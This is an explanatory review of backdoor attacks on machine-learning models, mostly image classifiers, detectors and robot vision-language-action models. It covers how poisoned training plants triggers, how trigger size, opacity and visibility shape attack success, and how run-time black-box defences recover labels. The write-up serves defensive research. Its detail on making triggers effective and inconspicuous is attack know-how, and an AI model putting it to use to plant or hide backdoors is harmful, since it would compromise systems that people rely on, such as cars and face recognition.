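# Defending deployed black-box models against backdoors at run time, and how trigger size affects the defence

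## What is a backdoor, and how is the size of its trigger measured?

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model, usually during training. The model responds normally to ordinary inputs, but when an input contains a secret pattern, called the trigger, it gives an answer the attacker chose in advance. Most research on backdoors concerns image classifiers, which assign each picture to one class from a fixed list, but *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (Gao, Doan and colleagues, 2020) also covers attacks on models that handle text, audio and source code.

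The people who run a model often did not train it and cannot look inside it. They can still check or alter each input as it arrives and monitor the model's answers, which is called a run-time defence. A common claim is that these defences cope with small triggers but weaken against large, visible ones. Testing this claim takes care because researchers measure trigger size in several ways that do not agree with each other.

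### How a backdoor gets into a model

An attacker might want a car's traffic-sign classifier to mistake a stop sign for a speed-limit sign whenever there is a small yellow sticker on it. The attacker copies some of the training pictures of stop signs, pastes the sticker onto each copy, changes the label from "stop" to "speed limit", and adds the copies to the training data. Training adjusts the classifier until its answers match the labels, and an easy way to match the false ones is to learn that the sticker means "speed limit".

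Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, carried out this attack on a network that finds and classifies signs in American road photographs. Their sticker was about the size of a Post-it note and sat at the bottom of the sign. The network labelled 90.3% of stickered stop signs as speed limits. On signs without a sticker its average accuracy was 89.3%, against 90.0% for an honestly trained network. They then put a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network called it a speed limit with 95% confidence. (They took the note down afterwards.)

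A buyer who tests this network on ordinary signs will find nothing wrong, since none of the test pictures has the sticker. Gu and colleagues found evidence of the backdoor inside the network, where three groups of neurons fired only when the sticker was present, but someone who can only send pictures and read answers can't see those neurons.

In this example the attacker controls the training, as a hired training service would, but an attacker with much less access can also succeed. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) assumes an attacker who knows neither the model nor the training set and can only add a few pictures to the training data. Against a face-recognition system with about 600,000 training images, 57 poisoned pictures of people in purple sunglasses gave a success rate above 90%. False labels are not essential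 either. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes "clean-label" attacks, in which every poisoned picture keeps its correct label, so a person checking the data sees no mismatch.

A backdoor can also arrive in a finished model that someone downloads and adapts. Gu and colleagues took their backdoored network for American traffic signs and retrained its last layers on clean data to recognise Swedish signs. The new network's accuracy was 74.9% on clean Swedish signs and 61.6% on signs with the sticker, while the sticker lowered the accuracy of a network without a backdoor by only 2.5 points. Gao and colleagues add that backdoors can come from poisoned software libraries, dishonest participants in collaborative training, and attacks that flip bits of the stored weights in the memory of a machine already in service, which inspecting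 the model before deployment cannot prevent.

### Scoring an attack and a defence

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs that receive the attacker's chosen answer. Clean accuracy (CA) is the share of inputs without a trigger that the model classifies correctly. A backdoor is dangerous when both are high.

A defence should lower the ASR and leave clean accuracy unchanged, but doing both is not enough. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 100 stop signs with the sticker pass through the classifier, first with no defence and then with each of two defences.

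| | Answer "speed limit" (the attacker's) | Answer "stop" (the truth) | Any other answer | ASR | Recovered accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 95 | 3 | 2 | 95% | 3% |
| Defence A | 4 | 88 | 8 | 4% | 88% |
| Defence B | 4 | 31 | 65 | 4% | 31% |

The two defences have the same ASR, but with Defence B the car misreads 69 stop signs in 100, perhaps because the defence blanks out so much of the picture that the sign is hard to make out. The difference shows up in recovered accuracy, the share of triggered inputs that get their true label after the defence has run. *Mask and Restore* (Sun, Pang and colleagues, 2023) abbreviates it as BA, *BDFirewall* (2025) uses PA, and *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a large comparison of attacks and defences, calls it robust accuracy.

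Wu and colleagues point out that ASR and recovered accuracy cannot add up to more than 100%, and that the remainder is the share of wrong answers other than the attacker's target. In their experiments, mostly with defences that act on the training data or the weights, this share grew with the number of classes, from smallest on a ten-class dataset to largest on one with 200 classes, where a disturbed picture has many more possible wrong labels.

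The limit of 100% holds only if the count excludes pictures that already belong to the attacker's target class. Abbasi and colleagues define ASR over the whole test set. Under that definition, a perfect ten-class model with no backdoor would score 10% on a balanced test set, because its correct answers on pictures of the target class would count as successful attacks.

A sticker limits the accuracy a defence can recover, because it hides part of the sign and can confuse even a model without a backdoor. In Gu and colleagues' experiments, the accuracy of a network without a backdoor fell from 90.0% on clean signs to 82.0% on stickered ones. A defence that recovers somewhat less than clean accuracy may therefore be doing nearly as well as possible on those images.

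Clean accuracy should also be measured with the defence switched on. *Beyond Small Patches* (2026) tests a defence named FLARE on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32×32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes. FLARE cut the ASR of one attack from 97.77% to 4.90%, but it also cut clean accuracy from 89.12% to 29.60%, which few users would accept.

Some defences only decide whether to reject an input, without trying to recover the correct label. Researchers score these on the share of triggered inputs they catch and the share of clean inputs they reject by mistake. For a car approaching a junction, rejecting the image is better than misreading a stop sign as a speed limit, but it still leaves the sign unidentified. For this kind of reason, Sun and colleagues set out to recover a label for every image, triggered or not.

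### Writing a trigger down

A sticker on a picture has a simple formula. Let x be the clean picture, t the trigger pattern, and m a mask of the same height and width as the picture that is 1 where the sticker goes and 0 everywhere else. The triggered picture x' is

x' = (1 − m)·x + m·t

with the multiplication done pixel by pixel. Where m is 0 the original pixel survives, and where m is 1 the sticker replaces it. Sun and colleagues use the formula in this form.

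A partly transparent trigger needs one more number, the opacity α, which runs from 0 (no effect) to 1 (solid):

x' = (1 − α·m)·x + α·m·t

If a sticker with brightness 240 covers a pixel with brightness 40, the result at α = 1 is 240, and the original value is lost. At α = 0.2 the result is 0.8·40 + 0.2·240 = 80, and most of the original pixel remains. The attacker can use a different α in training than in the attack. Chen and colleagues blended their sunglasses into the poisoned training pictures at α = 0.2, so that a person looking through the data would find them hard to spot, and then used solid sunglasses during the attack.

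Published values of α are easy to misread because many papers report transparency, the opposite of opacity, and some mix the two. *STRIP* (2019), which introduced a detection defence, uses transparencies from 50% to 90%, with 90% the faintest. *Scalable Backdoor Detection in Neural Networks* (2020) lists "transparency" values of 0.8 and 1.0, but 1.0 must mean solid, since a fully transparent trigger would leave the picture unchanged. *TrojanZoo* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), another benchmark of attacks and defences, multiplies the pattern by α in its formula, which makes α an opacity, but in its experiments α = 0 means a solid trigger and 0.8 a faint one. Its mask is also reversed, with 1 marking a pixel to keep.

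### The kinds of trigger

The solid sticker is a patch, the oldest and most studied kind of trigger. A blended overlay sets the mask to 1 over the whole picture and keeps the opacity low, so the trigger appears as a faint second image. Chen and colleagues used a Hello Kitty cartoon and random noise as overlays.

Warping does not fit the formula, because it adds nothing to the picture. *WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) lays a coarse 4×4 grid of points over the image, gives each point a small random shift, spreads the shifts smoothly over the pixels in between, and redraws the picture. The result looks like the original seen through slightly uneven glass. One fixed set of shifts is the trigger. During training, the network also sees pictures with other random warps under their correct labels, so that it learns to respond only to the trigger warp.

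A sample-specific trigger changes from one input to the next. Typically a second network generates a pattern for each picture, so a defender who recovers the pattern from one picture still doesn't know what the next will look like. Other triggers consist of several scattered pieces. Abbasi and colleagues describe an attack on collaborative training in which each dishonest participant plants only part of the pattern, so that no single contribution looks very suspicious.

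### Area, opacity and visibility

From here on, trigger size means the share of the input that the trigger occupies. For a patch, this is the number of 1s in the mask divided by the number of pixels in the picture. Papers usually give the patch's size in pixels instead, but a patch with more pixels can occupy a smaller share of its picture if the picture is larger.

| Patch (pixels) | Image (pixels) | Share of the image |
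|---|---|---|
| 1×1 | 32×32 | 0.1% |
| 3×3 | 32×32 | 0.9% |
| 7×7 | 32×32 | 4.8% |
| 7×7 | 224×224 | 0.1% |
| 15×15 | 224×224 | 0.4% |
| 49×49 | 224×224 | 4.8% |

A 15×15 patch on a 224×224 photograph has 25 times as many pixels as a 3×3 patch on a 32×32 one, but covers about half the share of the picture. Pang and colleagues report that their strongest attack needs either a larger or a more solid trigger on ImageNet photographs (224×224) than on CIFAR-10 images (32×32) to do about equally well. The larger trigger is 7×7 instead of 3×3, but it covers about one-ninth the share of the image.

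Resizing also makes trigger sizes in pixels harder to compare. Many of these experiments use GTSRB, a German traffic-sign dataset with 43 classes. Its images vary in size up to 250×250 pixels, and researchers commonly resize them all to 32×32 before classification. A sticker 55 pixels wide on the largest image shrinks to about 7 pixels but still covers the same share of the image.

A trigger's share of the area depends on whether one divides by the object or the whole image. Gu and colleagues scaled their sticker with the sign, so it covered a constant fraction of each sign but a tiny, varying fraction of the road scene. Some papers report a ratio instead of pixels. *Backdoor Attacks on Open Vocabulary Object Detectors via Multi-Modal Prompt Tuning* (2025) uses trigger sizes down to 0.05, which is 5% of the area if the ratio compares areas and 0.25% if it compares side lengths. The size of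 a scattered trigger is also ambiguous. Four 2×2 squares in the corners of a 32×32 image cover 1.6% of it, but the smallest box that contains them all is the whole image.

A trigger's area doesn't determine its opacity or whether a person would notice it. For example, a blended overlay covers 100% of the image at low opacity, while a one-pixel patch covers 0.1% at full opacity. Visibility depends on area, opacity and the pattern. Chen and colleagues judged that random noise can be blended in at a higher opacity (α) than a Hello Kitty image before people notice it.

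Nguyen and Tran measured how visible different triggers are to people. For each kind of trigger, they mixed 25 genuine traffic-sign pictures with 25 triggered versions, explained to 40 people how the attack worked, and asked them which pictures were genuine. People took triggered pictures for genuine 8.7% of the time when the trigger was a patch, 1.4% when it was a blended overlay and 38.6% when it was a warp, where guessing would give 50%. The overlay was the easiest to spot and the warp the hardest, although both alter the whole image. The patch, which covers by far the smallest area, fell in between.

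"Visible" can mean different things in different papers. *BDFirewall* sorts triggers into high, semi and low visibility, mainly by how they change the underlying pixels. Triggers that replace pixels are in the high group, and those that mix with them are in the semi group. By that rule, a single replaced pixel would count as highly visible. Wu and colleagues class the blended overlay as invisible, but Sun and colleagues call the same attack visible, and participants in Nguyen and Tran's test detected it almost every time.

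The visible and invisible labels also overlap with trigger size, which matters for the claim about large, visible triggers. Wu and colleagues class each of their 20 attacks as visible or invisible, and as local or global, depending on whether the trigger covers part of the image or all of it. All seven local triggers are visible, and nearly all the global ones are invisible. An experimenter who picks the visible attacks from that catalogue will therefore test almost only triggers that cover part of the image.

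## Why can a small trigger work and go unnoticed?

A network can learn a trigger of only a few pixels because the pattern is the same in every poisoned image and always comes with the same label. In an example from *STRIP*, the attacker stamps a small square on the bottom-right corner of 600 of the 50,000 training images of handwritten digits and relabels all 600 as "7". The resulting classifier labels 98.86% of clean digits correctly and labels 99.86% of digits with the square as "7".

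Handwritten sevens differ in slant, thickness and position, so the network needs many examples to learn what they have in common. The square has the same pixels at the same brightness every time, and every picture that contains it has the label "7", so the rule "square means 7" is never wrong on the training data. The rule also doesn't change the answers on clean digits. Suppose one neuron adds up the brightness of the pixels in that corner. On a clean digit the corner is black and the sum is 0, so the neuron has no effect on the answer, however much weight the network gives it. On a stamped digit the sum is always the same large number, and with enough weight it overrides the strokes of an 8 or a 3.

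By this reasoning, the trigger needs neither a recognisable shape nor a large area, and Pang and colleagues found evidence for both points. Scattering a patch's nine pixels at random over the picture raised the ASR of the plain patch attack from 72.4% to 97.6%. Shrinking the trigger to one solid pixel often gave an ASR above 95% with a loss of clean accuracy under 5%, although an attack that disguises its trigger as a reflection reached an ASR of only 77.7%.

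### What a larger trigger buys

In the same 2020 study, Pang and colleagues measured how much a larger trigger helps the attacker. On CIFAR-10 pictures, they enlarged the patch from 2×2 to 5×5 pixels (0.4% to 2.4% of the picture) while keeping the trigger faint (an opacity of 0.2) and the loss of clean accuracy under 3%. ASR rose by less than 10 points for most of their eight attacks, but by more than 30 for the reflection attack.

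Opacity mattered more than size. With the patch fixed at 3×3, the success rate of most attacks dropped sharply once the opacity fell below 0.4. This may be because blending makes a faint trigger vary from image to image. A solid trigger pixel of brightness 240 is 240 in every image, but at an opacity of 0.2 it can be anywhere from 48 to 252, depending on the pixel beneath it. Enlarging a faint trigger adds more pixels that vary in the same way.

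Pang and colleagues used ten classes of ImageNet photographs, so an attack success rate (ASR) near 10% means that the backdoor does not work.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, faint 3×3 (0.9% of the image) | ImageNet, solid 3×3 (0.02%) | ImageNet, faint 7×7 (0.1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain patch | 72.4% | 90.0% | 11.4% |
| Patch built to survive retraining | 100.0% | 97.4% | 11.4% |
| Trigger and model optimised together | 100.0% | 98.4% | 96.6% |

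The faint 7×7 patch has more than five times the area of the solid 3×3 one, yet six of the seven attacks tested with it scored between 11% and 12%. The exception was the attack that optimises the trigger and the model together. Making a small patch solid helps an attacker more than making it somewhat larger.

### The floor on size

Below some size a trigger stops working altogether. Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2022), in *FLIP*, found a sharp example in federated learning, where many participants each train a copy of a model on their own data and a server combines the copies. Some of the participants were attackers, and the model classified handwritten digits. These are the results without a defence:

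| Trigger size, as a multiple of the smallest | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.48% | 97.58% |
| 2 | 94.31% | 97.57% |
| 4 | 96.41% | 97.24% |
| 6 | 97.64% | 97.33% |
| 8 | 97.85% | 97.46% |

The smallest trigger almost never worked. Doubling its size brought nearly all the gain, and a further fourfold increase added less than four points. Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure to each attacker's trigger being too small for the combined model to recognise. The setting probably raised the minimum size needed, since each attacker took part in only one round of training and the honest participants' updates diluted what the model had learned in that round. With ordinary training, a single solid pixel can be enough, as Pang and colleagues showed.

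A trigger can also be large enough in training but too small in use. *DETOUR* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) tested this on an object detector, a model that draws boxes around the objects in a picture and names them. It trained the detector on a trigger 50 pixels wide in pictures 640 pixels wide, then resized the trigger for the attack. The detector recognised the trigger best at the size it had learned. At that size, the ASR was 87% for a solid trigger and 76% for one added on top of the picture without replacing what was there. At 10 pixels, the ASR fell to below 10% for the solid trigger and about 20% for the added one. At 100 pixels, it was about 70% for the solid trigger and about 30% for the added one.

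The 10-pixel trigger covers 0.02% of the picture, about the same share as the solid 3×3 patch that worked on ImageNet. The tasks differ, but the comparison suggests that there is no single minimum percentage. The minimum depends on the model's training data and on how it processes pictures. Liu and colleagues point out that a detector shrinks the picture in steps, so a very small pattern can disappear before it reaches the later layers.

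Liu and colleagues also report that larger triggers are less sensitive to misplacement. When they shifted the trigger around its training position, the average ASR was 12.8% for a 10-pixel trigger and 51.3% for a 50-pixel one. The test favoured the larger trigger, though, because they moved it in steps of 2 pixels and the smaller one in steps of 5.

Some attacks still work at trigger sizes where others weaken. In *Backdoor Attacks on Open Vocabulary Object Detectors via Multi-Modal Prompt Tuning*, larger triggers were generally more effective, but the best method still had an attack success rate of 75% at the smallest size tested.

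### Triggers in front of a camera

An attacker who edits image files can set the trigger's size exactly, but a sticker's size in the image depends on the camera's distance from the sign. From twice as far away, the sticker covers a quarter as much of the image, so the minimum trigger size limits the distance at which the sticker works.

Wenger, Passananti and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, photographed ten volunteers wearing seven ordinary objects and used the 3,205 pictures to attack face-recognition models. On one model, with a quarter of the training data poisoned, six of the objects, including sunglasses, a bandana, small dot stickers and temporary tattoos, had an attack success rate (ASR) of 98% or more. Earrings reached only 69% because they were not on the face, which the model relies on for recognition. Their size does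 not explain the result, since the tattoos were about as small and reached 99%. When the researchers digitally moved the earrings onto the face, the ASR rose to 99%, and when they moved the sunglasses off it, the ASR fell to 81%.

A larger trigger did help the attack when the picture quality was poor. Under blur, compression and noise, the two largest objects, the sunglasses and the bandana, kept a high attack success rate even where the model's accuracy on clean faces visibly dropped. For some of the smaller objects, the attack success rate fell along with the accuracy.

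Robot experiments from 2025 and 2026 differ on how much trigger size matters. They tested vision-language-action models, which steer a robot from camera images and a written instruction. *Goal-oriented Backdoor Attack against Vision-Language-Action Models via Physical Objects* (Zhou, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) used a box with a toxic-warning label as the trigger. When the box was present, one model carried out the attacker's task in 97.0% of cases and another in 58.4%. The size of the box made only a slight difference, while its colour mattered a good deal. These tests ran in a simulator, without a real camera. *BadVLA* (2025), which used patches as triggers, found that the attack success rate rose steadily with size and that position hardly mattered.

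The results in *FlipVLA* (2026) fall between those of the other two studies. A trigger object had an ASR of 81.03% at half its normal size, 90.22% at normal size and 91.68% at one and a half times normal size. The federated-learning experiment showed the same pattern, with a large gain just above the minimum size and little after that. The other two studies may disagree because they tested different parts of the size range.

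Distance matters less when the trigger is not itself an object. *CIS-BA* (2025) uses the spatial relation between objects in a scene as the trigger. In tests on real video, its ASR on two detectors was near 100% in four videos with varied conditions, and only about 5% lower in two videos with extreme angles and longer distances. A patch would look smaller from farther away, but the relation remains as long as the detector can recognise the objects.

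### Three ways to go unnoticed

A trigger can escape the notice of a person looking at the image, someone testing the model's accuracy, or an automatic filter checking inputs at run time. Papers call all of these "stealthy", but a trigger can evade one without evading the others. Of the three, only an attentive viewer is certain to notice a large, solid trigger, and even the viewer may not recognise it as an attack.

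A small patch does not fool an attentive person either, as Nguyen and Tran's test showed. Faint changes spread over the picture can be harder to spot. In *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026), 20 people who had been told what triggers look like tried to pick the one poisoned picture out of each group of five. They missed it almost 80% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed.

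Making a trigger this faint has drawbacks for the attacker. *IU* (2026) measures faintness with PSNR, a score in decibels that rises as the altered picture gets closer to the original. At 28 decibels the trigger was barely visible and the ASR was high, but the ASR fell at 32 and 34. Faint triggers also hold up poorly in the physical world. Liu and colleagues note that cameras have trouble capturing them, and that lighting and printing can wipe them out. A small solid patch avoids much of this problem, but anyone who looks closely can see it.

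Formulas for visibility do not establish which trigger is harder to see, because their results conflict. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues, 2026) found that small patches score well on measures that add up the change over the whole picture, because they alter few pixels, and badly on a measure of the largest change to any pixel, because they alter those pixels a lot.

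Accuracy tests miss small and large triggers alike. Tajalli and colleagues poisoned 0.3% of the CIFAR-10 training set, or 150 pictures. With a patch trigger, the model had a clean accuracy of 94.7%, the same as a model trained on clean data, and an attack success rate (ASR) of 100%. With an overlay covering the whole picture, clean accuracy and ASR were both 94.8%. In the federated-learning experiment, clean accuracy stayed above 97% while the trigger grew eightfold.

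Everyday objects are a partial exception because similar objects may appear in normal use. The trigger in *FlipVLA* was a red mug, and with an orange mug in its place, the robot succeeded at its proper task only 64.85% to 82.85% of the time. The similar colour may have set off the backdoor. An operator could notice such failures without knowing that a backdoor exists.

Whether an automatic filter catches a trigger depends on the filter and on what it can examine. Tajalli and colleagues found that patches and overlays change the picture relatively little by most measures but leave large traces in the network's internal activity and weights. A defender who sees only inputs and answers cannot examine those traces. Trigger size also doesn't reliably predict whether a run-time detector will catch the trigger. *STRIP* reports that its detector is insensitive to trigger size, but Wenger and colleagues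 found that the same detector missed most of their physical triggers, both small tattoos and large bandanas.

### When nobody is watching

*STRIP* argues that a visible trigger often goes unnoticed because many systems run on their own, and nobody sees an input unless the system raises an alert. A self-driving car, for example, responds to a stop sign without a passenger checking the sign first. A large trigger can also pass as something ordinary, such as graffiti on a wall or sunglasses on a face. Chen and colleagues had already shown in 2017 that a person could activate a backdoor in a face-recognition system by wearing real glasses in front of a camera.

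Triggers can also go unnoticed in the training data. *Flashy Backdoor* (2024) argues that people cannot realistically check large datasets for triggers by eye, because the work is slow and they make mistakes. An attacker who expects some checking can still hide the trigger there. Tajalli and colleagues list several attacks whose changes to the training pictures are smaller than the triggers used at run time.

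The argument is weaker where people are watching. A guard at a door might ignore sunglasses but would probably question someone with a cartoon printed across their face. Trigger size also matters if a run-time filter flags an input and passes it to a person, because a large sticker is easy to spot, while a single altered pixel may look like a camera fault. An attacker who expects that kind of review has a reason to keep the trigger small, but otherwise can choose whatever size works best.

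## What can a defender do without the weights or the training data?

A company that trains its own traffic-sign classifier can search its training pictures for stickers and inspect the finished network. A customer who sends photographs to an online service and gets back only a label, such as "stop", can do neither, but can send more photographs. Most defenders have less access than the company and more than the customer, and each kind of access they lack rules out a family of defences.

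### What each loss of access rules out

A defender who has the training data can remove poisoned pictures before training, for example by looking for pictures whose features do not match others with the same label. Another option is to change the training procedure so that the network does not learn the trigger. *Beyond Small Patches* points out that neither helps someone who receives a finished model. Even a copy of the original data may not help. In *Model Agnostic Defence against Backdoor Attacks in Machine Learning*, Udeshi, Peng and colleagues (2019) consider a customer who gives clean pictures to a contractor, who adds poisoned ones before training. The customer would find nothing wrong in the original pictures.

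Someone who holds the model file but not the data can still try to repair the model. Fine-Pruning removes neurons that the network hardly uses, since the backdoor may depend on them. Neural Cleanse searches class by class for a small pattern that pushes any picture into that class, then retrains the network to ignore the pattern. According to Udeshi and colleagues, Fine-Pruning reduces accuracy and Neural Cleanse is less effective against large triggers.

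Without the weights, a defender can't prune or retrain the model, but can still search for the trigger by trial and error. *Backdoor Learning* (2020), a survey, mentions a few methods that do this using only the model's probabilities or labels. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that one such method assumes unlimited queries, and that the work grows in proportion to the number of classes.

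Februus, a run-time defence from 2020, uses a network's activations, the numbers its inner layers compute for a particular input, to find the part of the picture that most influenced the answer. It then cuts that part out and fills the hole. A defender who cannot look inside the network has to find that part by covering pieces of the picture and watching whether the answer changes. Sun and colleagues found that their own black-box defence, BDMAE, did at least as well as Februus. On CIFAR-10 both defences had a recovered accuracy of about 91%. On the GTSRB traffic signs BDMAE reached 96.0% and Februus 73.9%, even though Sun and colleagues gave Februus newer tools for reading the network and picked its best threshold for each test.

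Many services return a probability for every class, such as 0.97 for "speed limit" and 0.02 for "stop". *STRIP* uses these probabilities. It blends the input with other pictures and treats the input as suspicious if the model stays certain of its answer. If a service returns only a hard label, the defender can't see how certain the model is. The defender could still count how many blended copies keep the same label, but this measure is much coarser, since ten copies give only 11 possible values.

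With hard labels, the defender mostly learns from each query whether an altered picture gets the same label as the original. The defences NEO (by Udeshi and colleagues), BDMAE and TRIM (from *Beyond Small Patches*) all cover or replace part of a picture and check whether the label changes.

Some defenders cannot afford extra queries, because the service charges for each one. *BDFirewall* assumes that the defender sends each picture only once, after purifying it. The defender has no answer to the original picture for comparison, so they can only apply the same procedure to every picture without finding out whether it helped.

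### "Black-box" covers different assumptions

The five defences below have all been presented as black-box methods, and none of them reads the weights or activations, but they differ considerably in what else they need.

| Defence | What it reads from the model | Extra queries per input | What else it needs | What it does with a triggered input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *STRIP* | Probabilities | 10 to 100 | A small set of clean pictures | Flags it |
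| NEO, by Udeshi and colleagues | Hard labels | 400 until it finds the trigger's position, then far fewer | Labelled pictures from the training set | Recovers a label |
| BDMAE, by Sun and colleagues | Hard labels | About 46 | A public image model | Recovers a label |
| TRIM, from *Beyond Small Patches* | Hard labels | At first, about 4 on CIFAR-10 and 50 on ImageNet photographs | Public models for dividing up, comparing and inpainting pictures | Recovers a label |
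| *BDFirewall* | Nothing before the final answer | 0 | A small clean dataset with the same classes, to train its own networks | Recovers a label |

The figure for BDMAE comes from its default settings. It sends 25 randomly masked copies of the picture, then 20 more to refine its estimate of where the trigger is, and finally the purified picture.

*Beyond Small Patches* calls a setting grey-box if the defender has validation data, meaning clean examples for the task. By that definition, STRIP, NEO and BDFirewall are grey-box defences, not black-box ones. Yu, Meerza and colleagues (2026) make the same objection to BDFirewall in *SemPurify*, because a defender may have no clean images for the task. However, BDFirewall's assumption about queries is the strictest in the table. A hospital that has plenty of its own scans but pays for every query would find BDFirewall the easiest to use, while a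 defender with free queries and no data would be better off with BDMAE or TRIM.

Papers sometimes misstate what a defence needs. Udeshi and colleagues write that NEO assumes no access to the training data, but its confirmation step uses labelled pictures from the training set. Customers who supplied those pictures to a contractor will have them, unlike customers of a ready-made service. The paper's comparison of defences also lists STRIP as needing poisoned data, but STRIP sets its alarm threshold using only clean pictures.

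A defender who uses public models to guard against a backdoor in a downloaded model has to trust those models too. Yu and colleagues use one public model to describe the picture in words and another to restore it, and they state that the describing model must itself be free of the backdoor.

### FIRE, a defence that reads the activations

FIRE, the run-time defence in *Kill it with FIRE* (Ahlers, Passon and colleagues, 2026), needs one more level of access than a black-box defence. It reads and changes the activations while the model processes an input, but leaves the weights alone. It is meant for a model that is already in service, for example in a car, where there is no time to retrain it.

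FIRE depends on a trigger moving the activations of different pictures in roughly the same direction. Suppose, to simplify, that one layer computes two numbers. A clean stop sign gives (3, 1), and the same sign with a sticker gives (3, 6). A clean yield sign gives (5, 2), and with the sticker (5, 7). The sticker adds (0, 5) each time, so subtracting (0, 5) from the activations of any stickered sign gives the later layers the numbers they would have received from a clean sign.

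A real defender does not have pictures of the same sign with and without the sticker. FIRE therefore relies on a separate detector to flag suspicious inputs and uses them to estimate the shift in activations in two ways. One estimate is the average activation of the flagged inputs minus the average for about 100 clean pictures. The other compares each flagged input with a blurred, colour-shifted copy of itself, because such changes tend to damage a trigger more than the object. FIRE averages the two estimates and subtracts the result from the input's activations, starting at the earliest layer and stopping at the first layer where the subtraction changes the model's answer.

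Ahlers and colleagues tested seven attacks on three combinations of network and dataset, 21 settings in all. They compared FIRE with ZIP, which needs no access to the model and disrupts the whole picture, then rebuilds it with an image generator. FIRE had higher recovered accuracy than ZIP in 9 settings on the first triggered input and in all 21 by the tenth. FIRE took 11 to 27 milliseconds per input, while ZIP took 1.4 to 1.6 seconds. On the tenth input, FIRE's recovered accuracy still ranged from 42% to 89%, while clean accuracy without any defence was above 90% in 18 of the settings.

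Access to the activations also makes large triggers easier to counter. BDMAE is designed only for triggers that occupy a small part of the picture. In a separate test, Ahlers and colleagues calculated the shift from pictures with and without a known trigger. For an overlay covering the whole of each CIFAR-10 picture, subtracting the shift gave a recovered accuracy of 93.0%, compared with a clean accuracy of 93.6%. The best layer for the correction depended on the kind of trigger. The patch was easy to cancel in the early layers, the warp only from the third of the five layers tested, and a sample-specific trigger only in the last.

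### One picture at a time, with no answer key

Sun and colleagues consider a defender who gets only hard labels from the model. Images arrive one at a time without true labels, and the image, the model or both may be clean.

Without true labels, the defender cannot tell whether a changed answer corrects an error or introduces one. If covering one corner of a picture changes the answer from "speed limit" to "stop", the cover may have hidden a trigger sticker or part of a real speed-limit sign. The defender also cannot tune the settings to the task, so Sun and colleagues used the same settings in all their experiments.

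Defending a clean model brings no benefit and can reduce its accuracy. When BDMAE was tested on clean models, accuracy fell from 93.8% to 93.3% on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet photographs in 100 classes, it fell from 82.7% to 69.8% with the larger of two public image models and to 59.3% with the smaller one. Sun and colleagues, who ran the tests, concluded that BDMAE barely affects accuracy, but only their CIFAR-10 results support that.

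Some defences improve by storing information from earlier inputs. NEO stores the position of a trigger once it has found one. TRIM stores the features of regions it has already checked, and after 1,000 pictures it had to inpaint only 10% of the candidate regions on CIFAR-10 and 28% on ImageNet. Stored information helps less against an attacker who needs to succeed only once. FIRE's recovered accuracy against a patch trigger on CIFAR-10 was 23% on the first triggered input and 86% on the tenth.

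Delay further limits the choice of defence. A car at 50 km/h travels about 20 metres while ZIP processes one picture and less than half a metre while FIRE does. TRIM can fill a region with Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, but this takes 5.87 seconds per region, during which the car travels about 80 metres. TRIM can also use a simple inpainting algorithm that takes 0.02 seconds. STRIP is fast because the model can process the blended copies together. Ten copies added about 6 milliseconds to a classification that took 4.6 milliseconds.

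BDMAE's 46 extra queries per picture add delay, and a customer who pays by the query would pay 47 times as much for each one. A million pictures would need 47 million queries.

### Rejecting an input or repairing it

Run-time defences leave the backdoor in the model, so a trigger will still work on any input that the defence skips. The defender doesn't know which inputs carry triggers, so they have to check or purify every one, although nearly all are probably clean.

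Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 pictures, of which 100 carry a trigger. A detector catches all 100 but also flags 1% of the clean pictures, the false-alarm rate *STRIP* uses for its main results. That adds 9,999 false alarms, so slightly under 1% of the 10,099 flagged pictures carry a trigger. A person who spent 30 seconds on each flagged picture would need about 84 hours to review them all.

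Published tests do not show that false flags can outnumber real ones, because a much larger share of their inputs is triggered. Udeshi and colleagues tested NEO on 500 traffic-sign pictures, 50 of them triggered. It flagged 38 triggered pictures and 8 clean ones, so 83% of its flags were right. At the same rates, a million pictures, 100 of them triggered, would produce 76 correct flags and about 17,800 false ones.

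If the service rejects every flagged picture, it refuses about 10,000 legitimate requests to stop 100 attacks. Rejection may be acceptable where an easy alternative exists, such as a guard who checks a pass when the face-recognition system refuses to open a door. Ahlers and colleagues point out that a car at a junction has no such alternative.

Mitigation makes a false alarm less harmful, because a clean picture usually keeps its correct label after purification. The size of this benefit depends on which pictures the service purifies. The table uses a hypothetical purifier that lowers clean accuracy by 2 percentage points.

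| What the service does | Effect on the 999,900 clean pictures |
|---|---|
| Reject every flagged picture | About 10,000 get no answer |
| Purify every picture | About 20,000 more get a wrong answer |
| Purify only the flagged pictures | About 200 more get a wrong answer |

BDMAE, BDFirewall and Yu and colleagues' defence purify every picture, so they do not depend on a detector. This can do more harm than rejecting flagged pictures, and the harm is harder to notice because a wrong answer looks like any other answer. Purifying only the flagged pictures does much less harm to clean users, but any trigger the detector misses reaches the model unchanged.

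False alarms also hurt FIRE, because it learns the trigger's effect from the flagged inputs. In tests by Ahlers and colleagues, its average recovered accuracy on the tenth input fell by 1.2 points when 10% of the flagged inputs were clean, and by 4.3 points when 20% were. In the example above, 99% of the flagged inputs would be clean, so FIRE's estimate of the shift would come almost entirely from pictures without a trigger. To bring the clean share down to 20%, the detector could raise only 25 false alarms in the million inputs, or one for every 40,000 clean pictures.

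## How can a triggered input be recognised from the model's answers?

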